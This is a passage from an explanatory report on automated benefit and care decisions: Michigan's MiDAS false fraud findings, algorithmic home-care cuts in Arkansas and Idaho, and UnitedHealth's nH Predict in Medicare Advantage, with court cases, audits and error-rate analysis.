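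Replying did not reliably help either. Grant Bauserman lost his job and collected unemployment benefits until March 2014. That December the agency told him he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested on time through its website, and the agency forwarded the case for a hearing, but the hearings office sent it back. In June 2015 the agency took his tax refund before considering the information he had supplied. In September it concluded that he had been entitled to the benefits, and it later returned the money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) recounts his case.

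The agency also used MiDAS to judge answers that people had given before the system existed. Hyon Pak filled in three paper questionnaires in September 2012. More than two years later, an employee typed his handwritten answers into MiDAS and opened fraud cases. Within about four hours, the program had decided and closed them. The agency eventually reversed the findings on appeal.

When neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible details, CSG advised the agency to spread earnings evenly over the period, much like income averaging in Robodebt. The agency determined, for example, that Khadija Cole had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks in the spring of 2014, and that it had overpaid her $362 in each. Her wages might have been that steady, but identical weekly figures are more likely to come from dividing a total than from payroll records. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement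 with the agency during her bankruptcy. She said she had never received the questionnaires or the findings.

### What a fraud finding was worth

For those 13 weeks the agency demanded repayment of $4,706 in benefits and a penalty of four times that amount, $18,824. Michigan law set the penalty for fraud at twice the overpayment below $500 and four times from $500 upwards, compared with Robodebt's extra charge of 10 percent. A finding of fraud therefore added more to the debt than the overpayment itself. A $1,000 overpayment led to a debt of $1,000 if it was treated as a mistake and $5,000 if it was treated as fraud. With the fraud penalty included, the total demand rose from $1,497 for an overpayment of $499 to $2,500 for one of $500.

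A fraud finding also made the money easier to collect. Bauserman's lawsuit cited a federal law that lets states use federal tax refunds to recover unemployment debts resulting from fraud. The law requires states to notify people, give them 60 days to present evidence, and consider that evidence. According to the lawsuit, people did not get the 60 days under MiDAS, and the evidence they sent was not considered.

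The agency stood to recover up to five times the overpayment and spent very little on each case, so if it considered only its own money, it would have had reason to accuse almost anyone with a discrepancy, as in the invented example earlier. But it could not collect most of what it demanded. In August 2017, after reviewing the cases of 49,910 people, it said it was refunding $20.8 million to those it had falsely accused. That is about $420 per person reviewed, a small fraction of demands such as Cahoo's $34,475. Individual amounts varied, however, and the agency had taken nothing from some people and nearly $6,000 from Mendyk.

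The refunds to the people accused covered penalties and interest, but not court charges or the late fees that families had run up with others. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports a statement by Democrats in the state House that many of these families had missed rent or car payments, lost homes to foreclosure or gone bankrupt.

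It is harder to establish whether the agency wanted false accusations for revenue. The record shows that it wrote the rule equating silence with fraud, that it had been told its staff were too lenient, and that it rejected protections its own consultants had proposed. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), it wanted the software to decide as many parts of the claims process as possible. One can infer from these facts, its debts and the earlier audit that money influenced the design, but convenience would also explain much of it. Lawson observed that the new form called for binary answers because MiDAS could process them easily, and a question about what someone had meant does not fit that format. The evidence of a financial motive is less direct than in Robodebt, where an official recalled a colleague rejecting a safeguard because the savings would fall short.

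### How often the findings were wrong

The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93 percent error rate, comes from the agency's first review, which covered one set of cases that the program had decided without staff. Carr, however, gives it as the system's error rate for the whole period from 2013 to 2015. The agency then reviewed fraud findings more widely and reported reversing 85 percent.

| Figure | What it counts |
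|---|---|
| 93% | Wrong fraud findings in the first review, among fully automated cases |
| 85% | Fraud findings reversed in the full review |
| 62,784 | Cases in the full review |
| 49,910 | People in those cases |
| About 40,000 | People wrongly accused, in a widely repeated estimate |
| 8% | Fraud findings that judges upheld on appeal |
| About 3,200 | People in the final court settlement |

If the 85 percent figure applies to all 62,784 cases, the agency made about 53,000 false findings. If it applies only to the fully automated cases, the total is lower. There were also more cases than people accused, because the agency accused some people more than once, including Mendyk, who had three findings against her.

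These error rates apply to findings of fraud, and a person whom the agency cleared of fraud could still have been overpaid. Mendyk conceded that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. Treating the misreporting as fraud rather than a mistake meant $22,702 in penalties for her. Bauserman, by contrast, had owed nothing.

The figure from appeals is harder to interpret. The Auditor General reported in February 2016 that judges had upheld the agency in 8 percent of fraud cases. They upheld it in 21 percent of other cases. In the remaining 92 percent of fraud cases, judges reversed or modified the agency's decision, dismissed the case, or sent it back to the agency, although FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) describes all of these cases as presumed innocent. People with a good case are also more likely to appeal. The review included people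 who had never appealed, and it still found that most of the accusations were wrong.

The individual cases in *Cahoo* suggest that removing staff was only part of the fault. Staff could make fraud findings too, but they used the same logic trees, so an examiner with an unanswered questionnaire had to reach the same result as the program. Michelle Davison's file names employees beside every step but one. The agency sent her questionnaire to an old address, and the first notice came back undelivered. She then telephoned with her new address, but nobody sent the questionnaire again. She won her appeal in 2017.

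It was hard to tell whether MiDAS or a person had decided a case. The file recorded the word "batch" whenever MiDAS moved a case forward by itself. An agency witness said an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk, but "batch" appears at the deciding steps, which took several seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The contractors who built and managed MiDAS argued that people had decided at least four of the five plaintiffs' cases. Lawson thought it made little difference whether a person was involved, because the rules compelled the outcome either way.

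### The agency turns it off

The agency had an early sign of trouble in its appeals. The number of cases waiting for a judge grew after mid-2013 and peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Deb Fragel, who helped people with their claims, told FOX 17 that claimants would take time off work to attend a hearing in person, and the judge would then dismiss the case. These hearings burdened claimants and the hearings office as well as the agency.

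The agency switched off automated fraud findings in August 2015, and that autumn it said employees would start double-checking the program's results. Its reply to the February 2016 audit generally agreed with the findings but focused on training, security and data exchange with the hearings office's computers. A second audit that April concluded that the agency still needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

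The wider review came after outside pressure. The federal Department of Labor looked into the automated findings, and Congressman Sander Levin called for a full review after the 93 percent figure became known. In *Zynda v. Arwood*, a federal lawsuit against agency officials, the state agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and re-examine its findings. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy.

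### Bauserman and the right to damages

Bauserman sued the agency in September 2015, three weeks before it cleared him. Teddy Broe, who had missed the agency's messages because they went to an online account he no longer used, later joined the case. The agency had already refunded what it took from each of them. They wanted compensation because it had taken their property without proper notice or a hearing, in breach of the state constitution's guarantee of due process.

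The agency first argued that the plaintiffs had sued too late. People had to give notice of a claim within six months, and in 2017 an appeals court agreed that the plaintiffs had missed the deadline. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the six months began when the agency first took someone's money, not when it issued the finding. This allowed Bauserman and Broe to continue their case, but it excluded everyone whose money the agency had first taken before 9 March 2015, about 17 months after MiDAS was launched.

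The agency also argued that people could already appeal under the unemployment law, so courts did not need to offer damages. The Supreme Court rejected this in July 2022 by four votes to three. Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote that a constitutional right without a remedy is not really a right. Courts could therefore award damages unless the constitution left enforcement to another branch or that branch had provided an adequate remedy. An appeal could correct a decision about benefits, but it could not compensate someone for losing money without a hearing. Justice David Viviano dissented, arguing that only the legislature may create a right to sue for damages and that the majority had given lawmakers no way of knowing which remedies the court would accept. Because the court was deciding whether the case could proceed, it took the plaintiffs' allegations as true.

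The state settled three months later for $20 million. The Michigan Attorney General acknowledged in *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* that the 2019 ruling had reduced the number of people who could claim. According to the Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023), the settlement covered people with an automated fraud finding whose money the agency first took on or after the March 2015 date. They could also apply to a hardship fund for harm beyond their direct losses.

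A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan reported about 3,200 class members, for an average of $6,250 each before lawyers' fees. Their lawyer said all of them would get back more than they had lost. But they were only about 6 percent of the 49,910 people whose cases the agency had reviewed. Some of the others had lost no money or had committed fraud, and others had lost their money too early to qualify.

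### The contractors and the supervisors

Cahoo and four others sued in federal court instead. Their suit initially named three contractors and nineteen agency employees as defendants. Over time, the plaintiffs lost all their claims except one about due process.

FAST and CSG then argued that the plaintiffs could not blame them for rules that the agency had written. FAST had coded the logic trees, but an agency witness confirmed that the agency alone controlled them. Lawson refused to dismiss the claims. He needed only to find that the harm was "fairly traceable" to the companies, a much lower standard than proving liability. He found that FAST had built the system and had to make its letter templates comply with the law, and that following the state's orders was no excuse when there were many reasons to question them. The case against CSG was closer, since bad advice alone would not have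 been enough. But CSG had also managed the project, monitored how MiDAS performed and analysed its costs and benefits, which should have alerted it to the problems.

In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for the two agency supervisors who remained in the case. Officials in such cases pay damages only if they broke law that was already clearly established, and Chief Judge Sutton (2023) wrote in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* that the plaintiffs had not shown this. The trial court had refused to let the plaintiffs represent a wider class. The four still suing had not lost benefits immediately when the software flagged them, and the state had first offered them several procedural protections. The ruling therefore has little bearing on people whose benefits the agency had stopped without notice, though such people had been part of the case at the beginning.

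### MiDAS in the pandemic

The agency kept MiDAS for its other work. At the peak of the pandemic in 2020, weekly claims reached 77 times their pre-pandemic average, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023). Criminals used stolen identities to claim benefits, while politicians of both parties pressed the agency to pay quickly.

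During the earlier scandal, the agency had typically paid people before accusing them of fraud, but now a fraud flag could keep them from being paid at all. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors in December 2023 that, outside the special federal programmes, it had set MiDAS to allow a stop on payments when the agency received conflicting information about an important fact. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud* reports that by 8 December 2022 the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80 percent of them. Many of these roughly 640,000 cases must have been real fraud, where the stop worked as intended, but any honest claimants among them were left waiting for money meant to replace their wages.

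Auditors mostly criticised the agency for being too lax. They found that it had paid more than $245 million on claims from ineligible people, including some who were in prison or dead, had calculated penalties too low about half the time, and might have missed another $840 million. Auditors had also complained about uncollected penalties before MiDAS. State legislators have since added to the pressure. WHMI's *Rep. Woolford's Subcommittee Finds Billions in MI Unemployment Fraud* reports their figure of $10.2 billion in fraudulent payments.

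In 2022 the agency also approved more than 76,000 waivers of pandemic overpayments, giving up $555 million it could have pursued. It halted collection on claims filed since March 2020 while it dealt with protests and appeals, whereas it had collected from Bauserman before an appeal.

### The replacement

In November 2022 the agency chose the consultancy Deloitte to build a new system for $78 million, and it signed the contract the following April. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New, modern computer system coming to UIA with Deloitte contract signing* (2023) promised faster claims and help in fighting fraud. The system, now called MiUI, was due to be fully working by 2025. Employers got the tax part early in 2026, and the agency launched the rest on 9 November 2026, taking the old online accounts permanently offline.

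*Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that state officials aim to automate routine work so that staff can give more attention to complicated claims. The agency also says that the new forms and letters are easier to understand. Claimants must now confirm every week, instead of every two weeks, that they still qualify. The agency warned that this new schedule, or the time the old system was down, would cause some claimants to receive notices saying they were late. It advised them to answer any questionnaire promptly, according to Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment system, MiUI* (2026). The agency promised to review each case individually and expected to find that most of these claimants had not been late or had a good reason.

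## Home care hours in Arkansas and Idaho

While Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefit rules and MiDAS all took money back from people, Arkansas and Idaho used algorithms to ration disabled people's home care. Arkansas sorted people into groups by written rules, and Idaho applied a fixed formula built from past records with statistical software. Neither algorithm learned from new cases.

Medicaid pays for people with severe disabilities to live in an institution, but states can let them give up that entitlement in return for care at home, such as help with washing, dressing, eating and using the toilet. Home care usually costs less. Arkansas estimated that supporting someone on its home care programme cost $18,170 on average, compared with $50,100 in a nursing home or other institution.

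To plan that care, a nurse can use a questionnaire to learn that a person cannot turn over in bed, then decide how often someone needs to come and help. The questionnaire limits care if the state assigns a fixed number of hours to each pattern of answers and no longer lets the nurse override the result. Arkansas did this in 2016 with a questionnaire it already had.

### How Arkansas turned answers into hours

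Until 2013, a nurse from the Arkansas Department of Human Services visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of care to give. That year the department introduced ArPath, a questionnaire with more than 280 questions, but nurses still set the hours, according to *ARChoices*, a 2017 guide by Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyers who represented people on the programme. The department states that it at first used ArPath only to decide who was eligible. In January 2016 it merged two older programmes into one called ARChoices, and an algorithm began to set the hours.

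The algorithm, known as Resource Utilization Groups or RUGs, came from interRAI, a nonprofit coalition of health researchers. According to The Verge's report *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018), the algorithm sorted people into 23 groups using about 60 descriptions, symptoms and ailments. Some of these concerned illnesses and treatments, such as multiple sclerosis, pressure sores or ventilator use. Others were scores from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent) for activities such as eating, moving in bed and getting on and off the toilet.

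Everyone in a group got the same number of hours. The department chose these numbers and later admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind them.

Everyone in a group got the same hours, so a small difference in someone's answers could have a large effect if it moved them to another group. A Guardian report reproduced by the AI Incident Database gives the example of a fever in the previous three days, which could add one point and greatly change a person's hours for the whole year. Two people with the same disability could therefore get different amounts of care because one was ill when the nurse came.

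The state argued that the algorithm made decisions more consistent. Two nurses may give different hours to people with the same needs, but a fixed rule gives the same hours whenever the answers are the same. The department said that the federal agency overseeing Medicaid had approved ARChoices on the understanding that it would use an "objective tool". The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that an official at that agency confirmed in June 2018 that it would not accept "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion".

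This is a reasonable argument, but the rule removed only the differences in how nurses turned answers into hours. Nurses could still disagree or make mistakes when filling in the questionnaire. One assessor recorded that a man with two amputations had no mobility problem because he could get around in a wheelchair. Under the old system, a nurse who noticed such an absurd result could have given him more hours.

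### Who lost hours

The department did not regularly count the people whose hours it cut. In a May 2016 review, it found that the algorithm had reduced the hours of 47 percent of people on the programme, or about 4,000. The rest kept their hours or gained some. The department gave no figures for the size of the cuts or increases, so it is unclear whether the algorithm reduced total care or mainly moved it from some people to others.

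There is some evidence that people with the greatest needs lost the most. Of the roughly 100 people who had come to Legal Aid for help over the previous year, most had been getting at least 40 hours a week and had lost between 20 and 60 percent of them. People with large cuts are more likely to look for a lawyer, so these clients were not typical. But the new ceilings fit the same pattern. One of the older programmes had allowed up to 56 hours a week. ARChoices allowed up to 81, but by September 2016 nobody had qualified for that many, and in November only 158 people were in the group that got 46.

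During the litigation, lawyers discovered that the software vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes, and several people had lost hours by mistake (The Markup, 2020). In a federal trial, the department's software and the founder of the RUGs system produced different results for the same person, even though the state had adopted the algorithm for consistency.

The director of the division that ran the programme and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm, could not explain it and knew of no colleague who could, so the department was poorly placed to notice problems with it. People could appeal against their own cuts, but Tech Policy Press points out that winning an appeal leaves the algorithm unchanged for everyone else.

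### The Ledgerwood case

Legal Aid won its federal case in November 2016, but this solved only some of its clients' problems. In January 2017 seven people on the programme sued in a state court. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, they said the switch to the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent. For someone on the old maximum of 56 hours a week, a 43 percent cut would leave about 32. The effects of the cuts included people going without food, staying in soiled clothes and facing a greater risk of falls, according to a summary of the case by Midpage (2017).

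Their legal argument was procedural. The department had published a notice of its new rules, as state law required, but the notice did not mention that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement. In February 2017 the court stopped the department from reassessing the seven plaintiffs and cutting their hours, and the state's Supreme Court upheld this order in November. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the notice had been inadequate and barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly.

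The department proposed an emergency rule, and a committee of state legislators approved it the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). The dispute led to a contempt order against the department, but the Supreme Court overturned it in April 2019. The chief justice dissented, writing that the department appeared to have circumvented Griffen's ruling and that it had not shown it even asked the federal agency about using another method, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

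By then Arkansas had replaced RUGs. From January 2019 it used a different assessment and standard times for individual tasks, such as bathing. People can check a list of tasks more easily than a group number, but they will still get too little care if the standard times are too short.

The state also changed what happens during an appeal. In 2017 people had to appeal within 10 days to keep their hours until the hearing, and if they lost, they owed the state for the extra care. The Arkansas Department of Human Services later proposed rule changes that made care continue automatically unless the person opted out. The changes, costing about $13 million in the 2022 financial year, also added places to the programme and raised the rates it paid for care.

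### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho gave each adult with a developmental disability an annual budget in dollars instead of a number of hours. In January 2012 a group of them sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. They alleged that the state had cut budgets by as much as 42 percent without explanation, according to Courthouse News. The ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties organisation that represents the plaintiffs, recounts in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets" and refused to disclose the formula.

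Judge B. Lynn Winmill examined the formula in detail in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). An assessor interviewed the person, usually with a relative or guardian, and filled in a form about the person's needs. The software started from a base figure and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. One plaintiff's base figure for 2011–12 was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing it to $30,167.94 before further adjustments. She then had to plan services that cost no more than the final budget.

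The state had built this formula from a small part of its data. It began with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. It dropped another 643 because their identity numbers matched nothing in its systems, and others because they were incomplete or unbelievable, including one that gave a person a budget of $24 million. The state loaded the remaining 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733 of them. It left out 79 percent of the original records. The judgment gives the figure as 66 percent, which fits only if the count starts from the roughly 2,200 records left after the first discard.

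The state replied that its final sample was statistically significant. A random sample of 733 might well be large enough for a programme with about 3,600 participants, but these records had not dropped out at random, because a change in record-keeping had left the region around Caldwell substantially underrepresented. Winmill also thought that, with so many known errors, there were probably others nobody had found.

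State officials estimated that the formula gave between 10 and 15 percent of participants too little, or roughly 360 to 540 people. They pointed out that the average participant spent less than their budget. Winmill answered that this did not help the hundreds whose budgets fell short. The state knew it should recalibrate the formula every year but had not done so, and it had never checked how many budgets were inadequate. A manager testified that the state had planned regular tests but stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit.

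Until the state abolished the process, staff reconsidered budgets when people objected, and they raised 62 percent of those they reviewed. This suggests that human review was catching many mistakes, although, like Michigan's appeal figures, it is not an error rate for the whole programme.

The remaining appeal was hard to win. A manager could raise a budget only for "health and safety", a phrase that neither the law nor the state's rules defined. A few points on the assessment could change a budget by thousands of dollars, but people could not use the assessor's scoring booklet at the hearing because the publisher wanted it kept confidential. And 859 participants had no guardian and did not live with a close relative who might have helped them.

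On 28 March 2016 Winmill ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, in breach of due process. He ordered the state to produce plans to improve the formula and test it regularly, define "health and safety", and let people challenge their scores with the booklet. The state also had to ensure that each person had a competent representative before it confirmed a cut.

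The parties settled, and Idaho agreed to develop a new tool, aiming to finish in about two years. It chose a questionnaire whose publisher would not let participants see the manual. In 2023 the court ruled that keeping the manual secret would be unconstitutional, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), and the publisher stopped working with the state. Idaho had also missed a court deadline of June 2022. Winmill held the state in contempt in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), though he called the decision close and accepted that officials had made serious efforts.

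The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (January 2026) described the state as "back to square one". Until a new tool is ready, each person keeps the highest budget they have had since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The *Overview* also sets out an option to save money by cutting care providers' rates. Together with an earlier cut, this would lower the rates by 10 percent. People's budgets would stay the same, but fewer providers might be willing to work for them.

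### Measuring need and scaling to a budget

Evidence from both states shows that their algorithms were inaccurate. But even an accurate formula rations care if the state scales its results to fit a fixed total. Suppose four people need 100 hours of care a week between them, but the state will pay for only 75, so it measures each person's need and multiplies the result by 75/100. The table compares an accurate tool with a faulty one that mixes up the second and fourth person.

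| | Hours needed | Accurate tool, scaled | Faulty tool, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Second person | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| Third person | 30 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Fourth person | 40 | 30 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Unmet need | | 25 | 35 |

Correcting the tool doubles the fourth person's hours and reduces the unmet need from 35 hours to 25. Greater accuracy cannot reduce it further, because the state pays for 25 fewer hours than people need. If a fifth person who needs 25 hours joins the programme and the state still pays for 75 hours in total, the multiplier falls to 0.6 and the fourth person's hours drop from 30 to 24, although their condition has not changed.

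Every programme has some limit, and an equal percentage cut may be fairer than a waiting list. But if the state records 30 hours as the fourth person's assessed need, its records will not show the 10 hours that were cut. The person also cannot recover those hours on appeal, because they can dispute only the questionnaire answers, which are correct.

Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who designed the Arkansas algorithm, has acknowledged that it is meant to allocate scarce resources, not to calculate how many hours people need, according to Slashdot's summary of the Guardian report. Vincent Mor, a health policy professor at Brown University and another member of interRAI, said states had taken different approaches to sharing out home care, and some smaller ones relied on personal assessments alone. The University of Michigan IHPI, a health policy institute, reprinted his comments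 from The Verge.

If Fries is right, the groups could at most rank people by how much care they were likely to use, and the state had to decide how many hours each group would get. Arkansas may have based those hours on need, on the money available or on both, but this is hard to check without the lost data. Idaho built its formula partly from records of what Medicaid had paid for people's care. Even with perfect records, such a formula would predict what similar people had received in the past, so it would carry over any shortfall in their care.

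Neither court ruled that a state must pay for all the care people need. Griffen's decision was about public notice. The Idaho plaintiffs asked Winmill to rule that any budget-driven cut to necessary services would breach disability discrimination law by putting people at serious risk of ending up in an institution. He declined, leaving the question to be decided for each person, and wrote elsewhere in the judgment that "no state entitlement comes without budgetary limitations".

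Other states have continued to adopt interRAI's tools. Nebraska began using them in 2021, according to the Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services' *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026). KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026) reports that almost 900 people there have had their funding cut, and that Ohio and Indiana are introducing the system too. In May 2026 a Nebraskan named Nicholas Bessey sued to make the state adopt an "objective assessment process", according to the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*. Arkansas had also used the word "objective" to defend RUGs. In August 2026, Nebraska hired a consulting firm to review the tool, according to Dunker's *Nebraska HHS hires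 consultant to review disability assessment tool* (2026).

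## Predicted recovery times in American Medicare plans

Arkansas and Idaho were rationing public money. Private insurers make similar decisions about older people's care in Medicare Advantage, and they can keep some of what they save. Medicare is America's public health insurance for people aged 65 and over, and by 2023 more than half of those eligible had a Medicare Advantage plan instead of traditional Medicare. The government pays the insurer a set sum for each member, and the insurer must cover nearly everything traditional Medicare covers.

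An insurer can save a lot by refusing to pay for care after a hospital stay. Someone recovering from a stroke or a broken hip may move to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing and therapy, or go home and have a nurse visit. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) puts the average cost to traditional Medicare in 2022 at $14,650 for a nursing facility stay and $1,907 for 30 days of home visits. Insurers usually decide in advance whether to pay for a stay, a step called prior authorisation. They can also review the need for care during the stay and stop paying.

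### What nH Predict does

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, based on what happened to similar patients. It belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages this kind of care for several insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the parent of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in 2020. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company calls nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps patients and staff plan for future needs. An estimate is useful for that, since a family that expects a stay of about 17 days can have a stair rail fitted in time.

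People suing the company call the tool artificial intelligence. The public record does not make clear whether it uses machine learning or simpler statistics, and in March 2026 a court declined to make the company hand over its data and source code.

Critics say that the company turned these estimates into dates for ending payment. The Senate investigators obtained a naviHealth document about a patient who entered a nursing facility on 3 June 2019. The document projected 16.6 days of care, and the patient's lawyer said that naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day. This is a single case from before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and the patient might have been ready to leave.

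Even an accurate average makes a poor end date for care. Suppose ten similar patients need 8, 9, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 22, 26 and 31 days, which average 16.6. If the insurer stops paying after day 17, four of them lose a total of 29 days of care. The other six leave earlier and gain no days, so the insurer pays for 137 days instead of 166. If it then calculated the next average from these shortened stays, the result would be 13.7 days.

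### The evidence for a change of use

The claim that managers held staff to the predictions comes mainly from journalism. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth was using its algorithm to set lengths of stay, and that UnitedHealthcare's performance goals required reviewers to keep strictly to such recommendations. The Senate subcommittee's majority staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, but the subcommittee relied on STAT for this point. It thought informal pressure on employees was unlikely to show up in official documents.

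The internal documents the subcommittee did obtain are suggestive. Notes to a January 2022 presentation describe a naviHealth employee completing nH Predict while the patient is still in hospital, "to determine optimal" placement afterwards. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the notes were wrong if they implied that the tool decided admissions. Minutes of an April 2021 committee meeting concern a different model, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those a person had to review. In testing, the model had sped up reviews and increased refusals. The minutes attribute the extra refusals to evidence that the original reviewers had missed, and that committee tentatively approved the model a month later.

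In its court filings, UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. It says the tool is used by care coordinators, who are nurses or therapists and can approve care but not refuse it. If they cannot tell whether care is necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians, who reviews the patient's records and decides. Even if this account is accurate, the tool could still have a lot of influence, because the coordinators choose which cases reach a physician. A coordinator whose performance review depended on the predicted date would have a reason to refer any patient who stayed past it.

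The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, told insurers in February 2024 that they could use AI to help predict a length of stay but had to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. The subcommittee complained that CMS had not explained how to keep the prediction from influencing the decision.

### Refusals by year

Insurers did not have to publish their refusals by type of care, so the subcommittee asked for the figures. The table gives UnitedHealthcare's figures for three kinds of facility. Rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy, and long-term hospitals treat critically ill people for extended periods.

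| Year | Skilled nursing facilities | Rehabilitation facilities | Long-term hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.4% of 215,469 requests | 43.6% of 34,476 | 53.7% of 7,802 |
| 2020 | 4.1% of 198,453 | 41.8% of 34,546 | 50.9% of 7,194 |
| 2021 | 7.3% of 252,873 | 55.4% of 45,682 | 69.2% of 9,189 |
| 2022 | 12.6% of 272,687 | 71.4% of 46,395 | 83.7% of 8,393 |

UnitedHealthcare's refusals of nursing facility care rose from about 3,000 to about 34,000 a year. Its refusal rate for all services rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent, so the change was not visible in the figures it had to report.

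nH Predict's role in this is less clear. About 40 percent of the additional refusals were for rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the evidence shows that UnitedHealthcare does not use the tool there. Humana had worked with naviHealth since 2017, yet its refusal rate for nursing facilities fell from 7.1 percent in 2019 to 6.3 percent in 2022. CVS's rate stayed between 18 and 20 percent over the same period. The figures also count refused admissions, while the alleged misuse of predictions mostly concerns patients who had already been admitted.

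It is unclear when naviHealth began managing this care for UnitedHealthcare. The subcommittee treats 2022 as the first full year, but the company says naviHealth began some of the work in July 2019. The figures show that UnitedHealthcare became much stricter as naviHealth's role grew, but not which part of naviHealth's work was responsible.

The clearest evidence of a financial motive comes from CVS. In a May 2019 presentation, it calculated that refusing requests for inpatient facilities had saved more than $660 million in 2018. In 2022 it gave low priority to a plan to require fewer authorisations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

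### What appeals can and cannot show

In 2024 Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million requests for all kinds of care and wholly or partly refused 4.1 million (7.7 percent). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the decisions appealed, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

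The federal health department's inspector general examined care after hospital stays more closely, using June 2024 data from 19 insurers. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarizes the results. The last column below multiplies the share of refusals appealed by the share of appeals that succeeded.

| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed, out of all refusals |
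|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

naviHealth processed half of the nursing facility requests and refused 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent for insurers that did the work themselves. Insurers reversed 97 percent of its refusals on appeal, as HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports.

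It is tempting to conclude that about 95 percent of nursing facility refusals were wrong. But of every 100 refusals, patients appealed only 18, and the insurers reversed about 17. Nobody re-examined the other 82. If *a* is the share appealed, *r* the share of appeals that succeed and *u* the unknown share of mistakes among the rest, the overall error rate is

*ar* + (1 − *a*)*u* = 0.17 + 0.82*u*

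The share of all refusals that were wrong could be from 17 percent, if every unchallenged refusal was right, to 99 percent, if they were all wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put *u*, the share of unchallenged refusals that were wrong, below 95 percent. But some people with good cases are too ill to appeal, or go home because they cannot pay for the facility while they wait.

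Even the lower figure is based on the assumption that every reversal corrected a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor later supplied. Insurers also have a reason to give in on appeal, because a refusal they uphold goes to an independent reviewer, and losing that review damages the plan's public quality rating.

Checking a sample of refusals, including ones nobody appealed, gives a better estimate. The inspector general did this for refusals from 2019 and found that 13 percent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That estimate covers all kinds of care and predates most of the increase at UnitedHealthcare, so it cannot be used as an error rate for nH Predict. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that the company knew its model "has a 90% error rate", according to Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit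 Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026). A high reversal rate on appeal would not be enough to establish the allegation.

Reversal rates could also become less informative over time. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to end in an appeal. The group said its aim was to make the correct decision early. But if an insurer took more care only with patients who were likely to appeal, its reversal rate would fall while it continued to wrongly refuse others.

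### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

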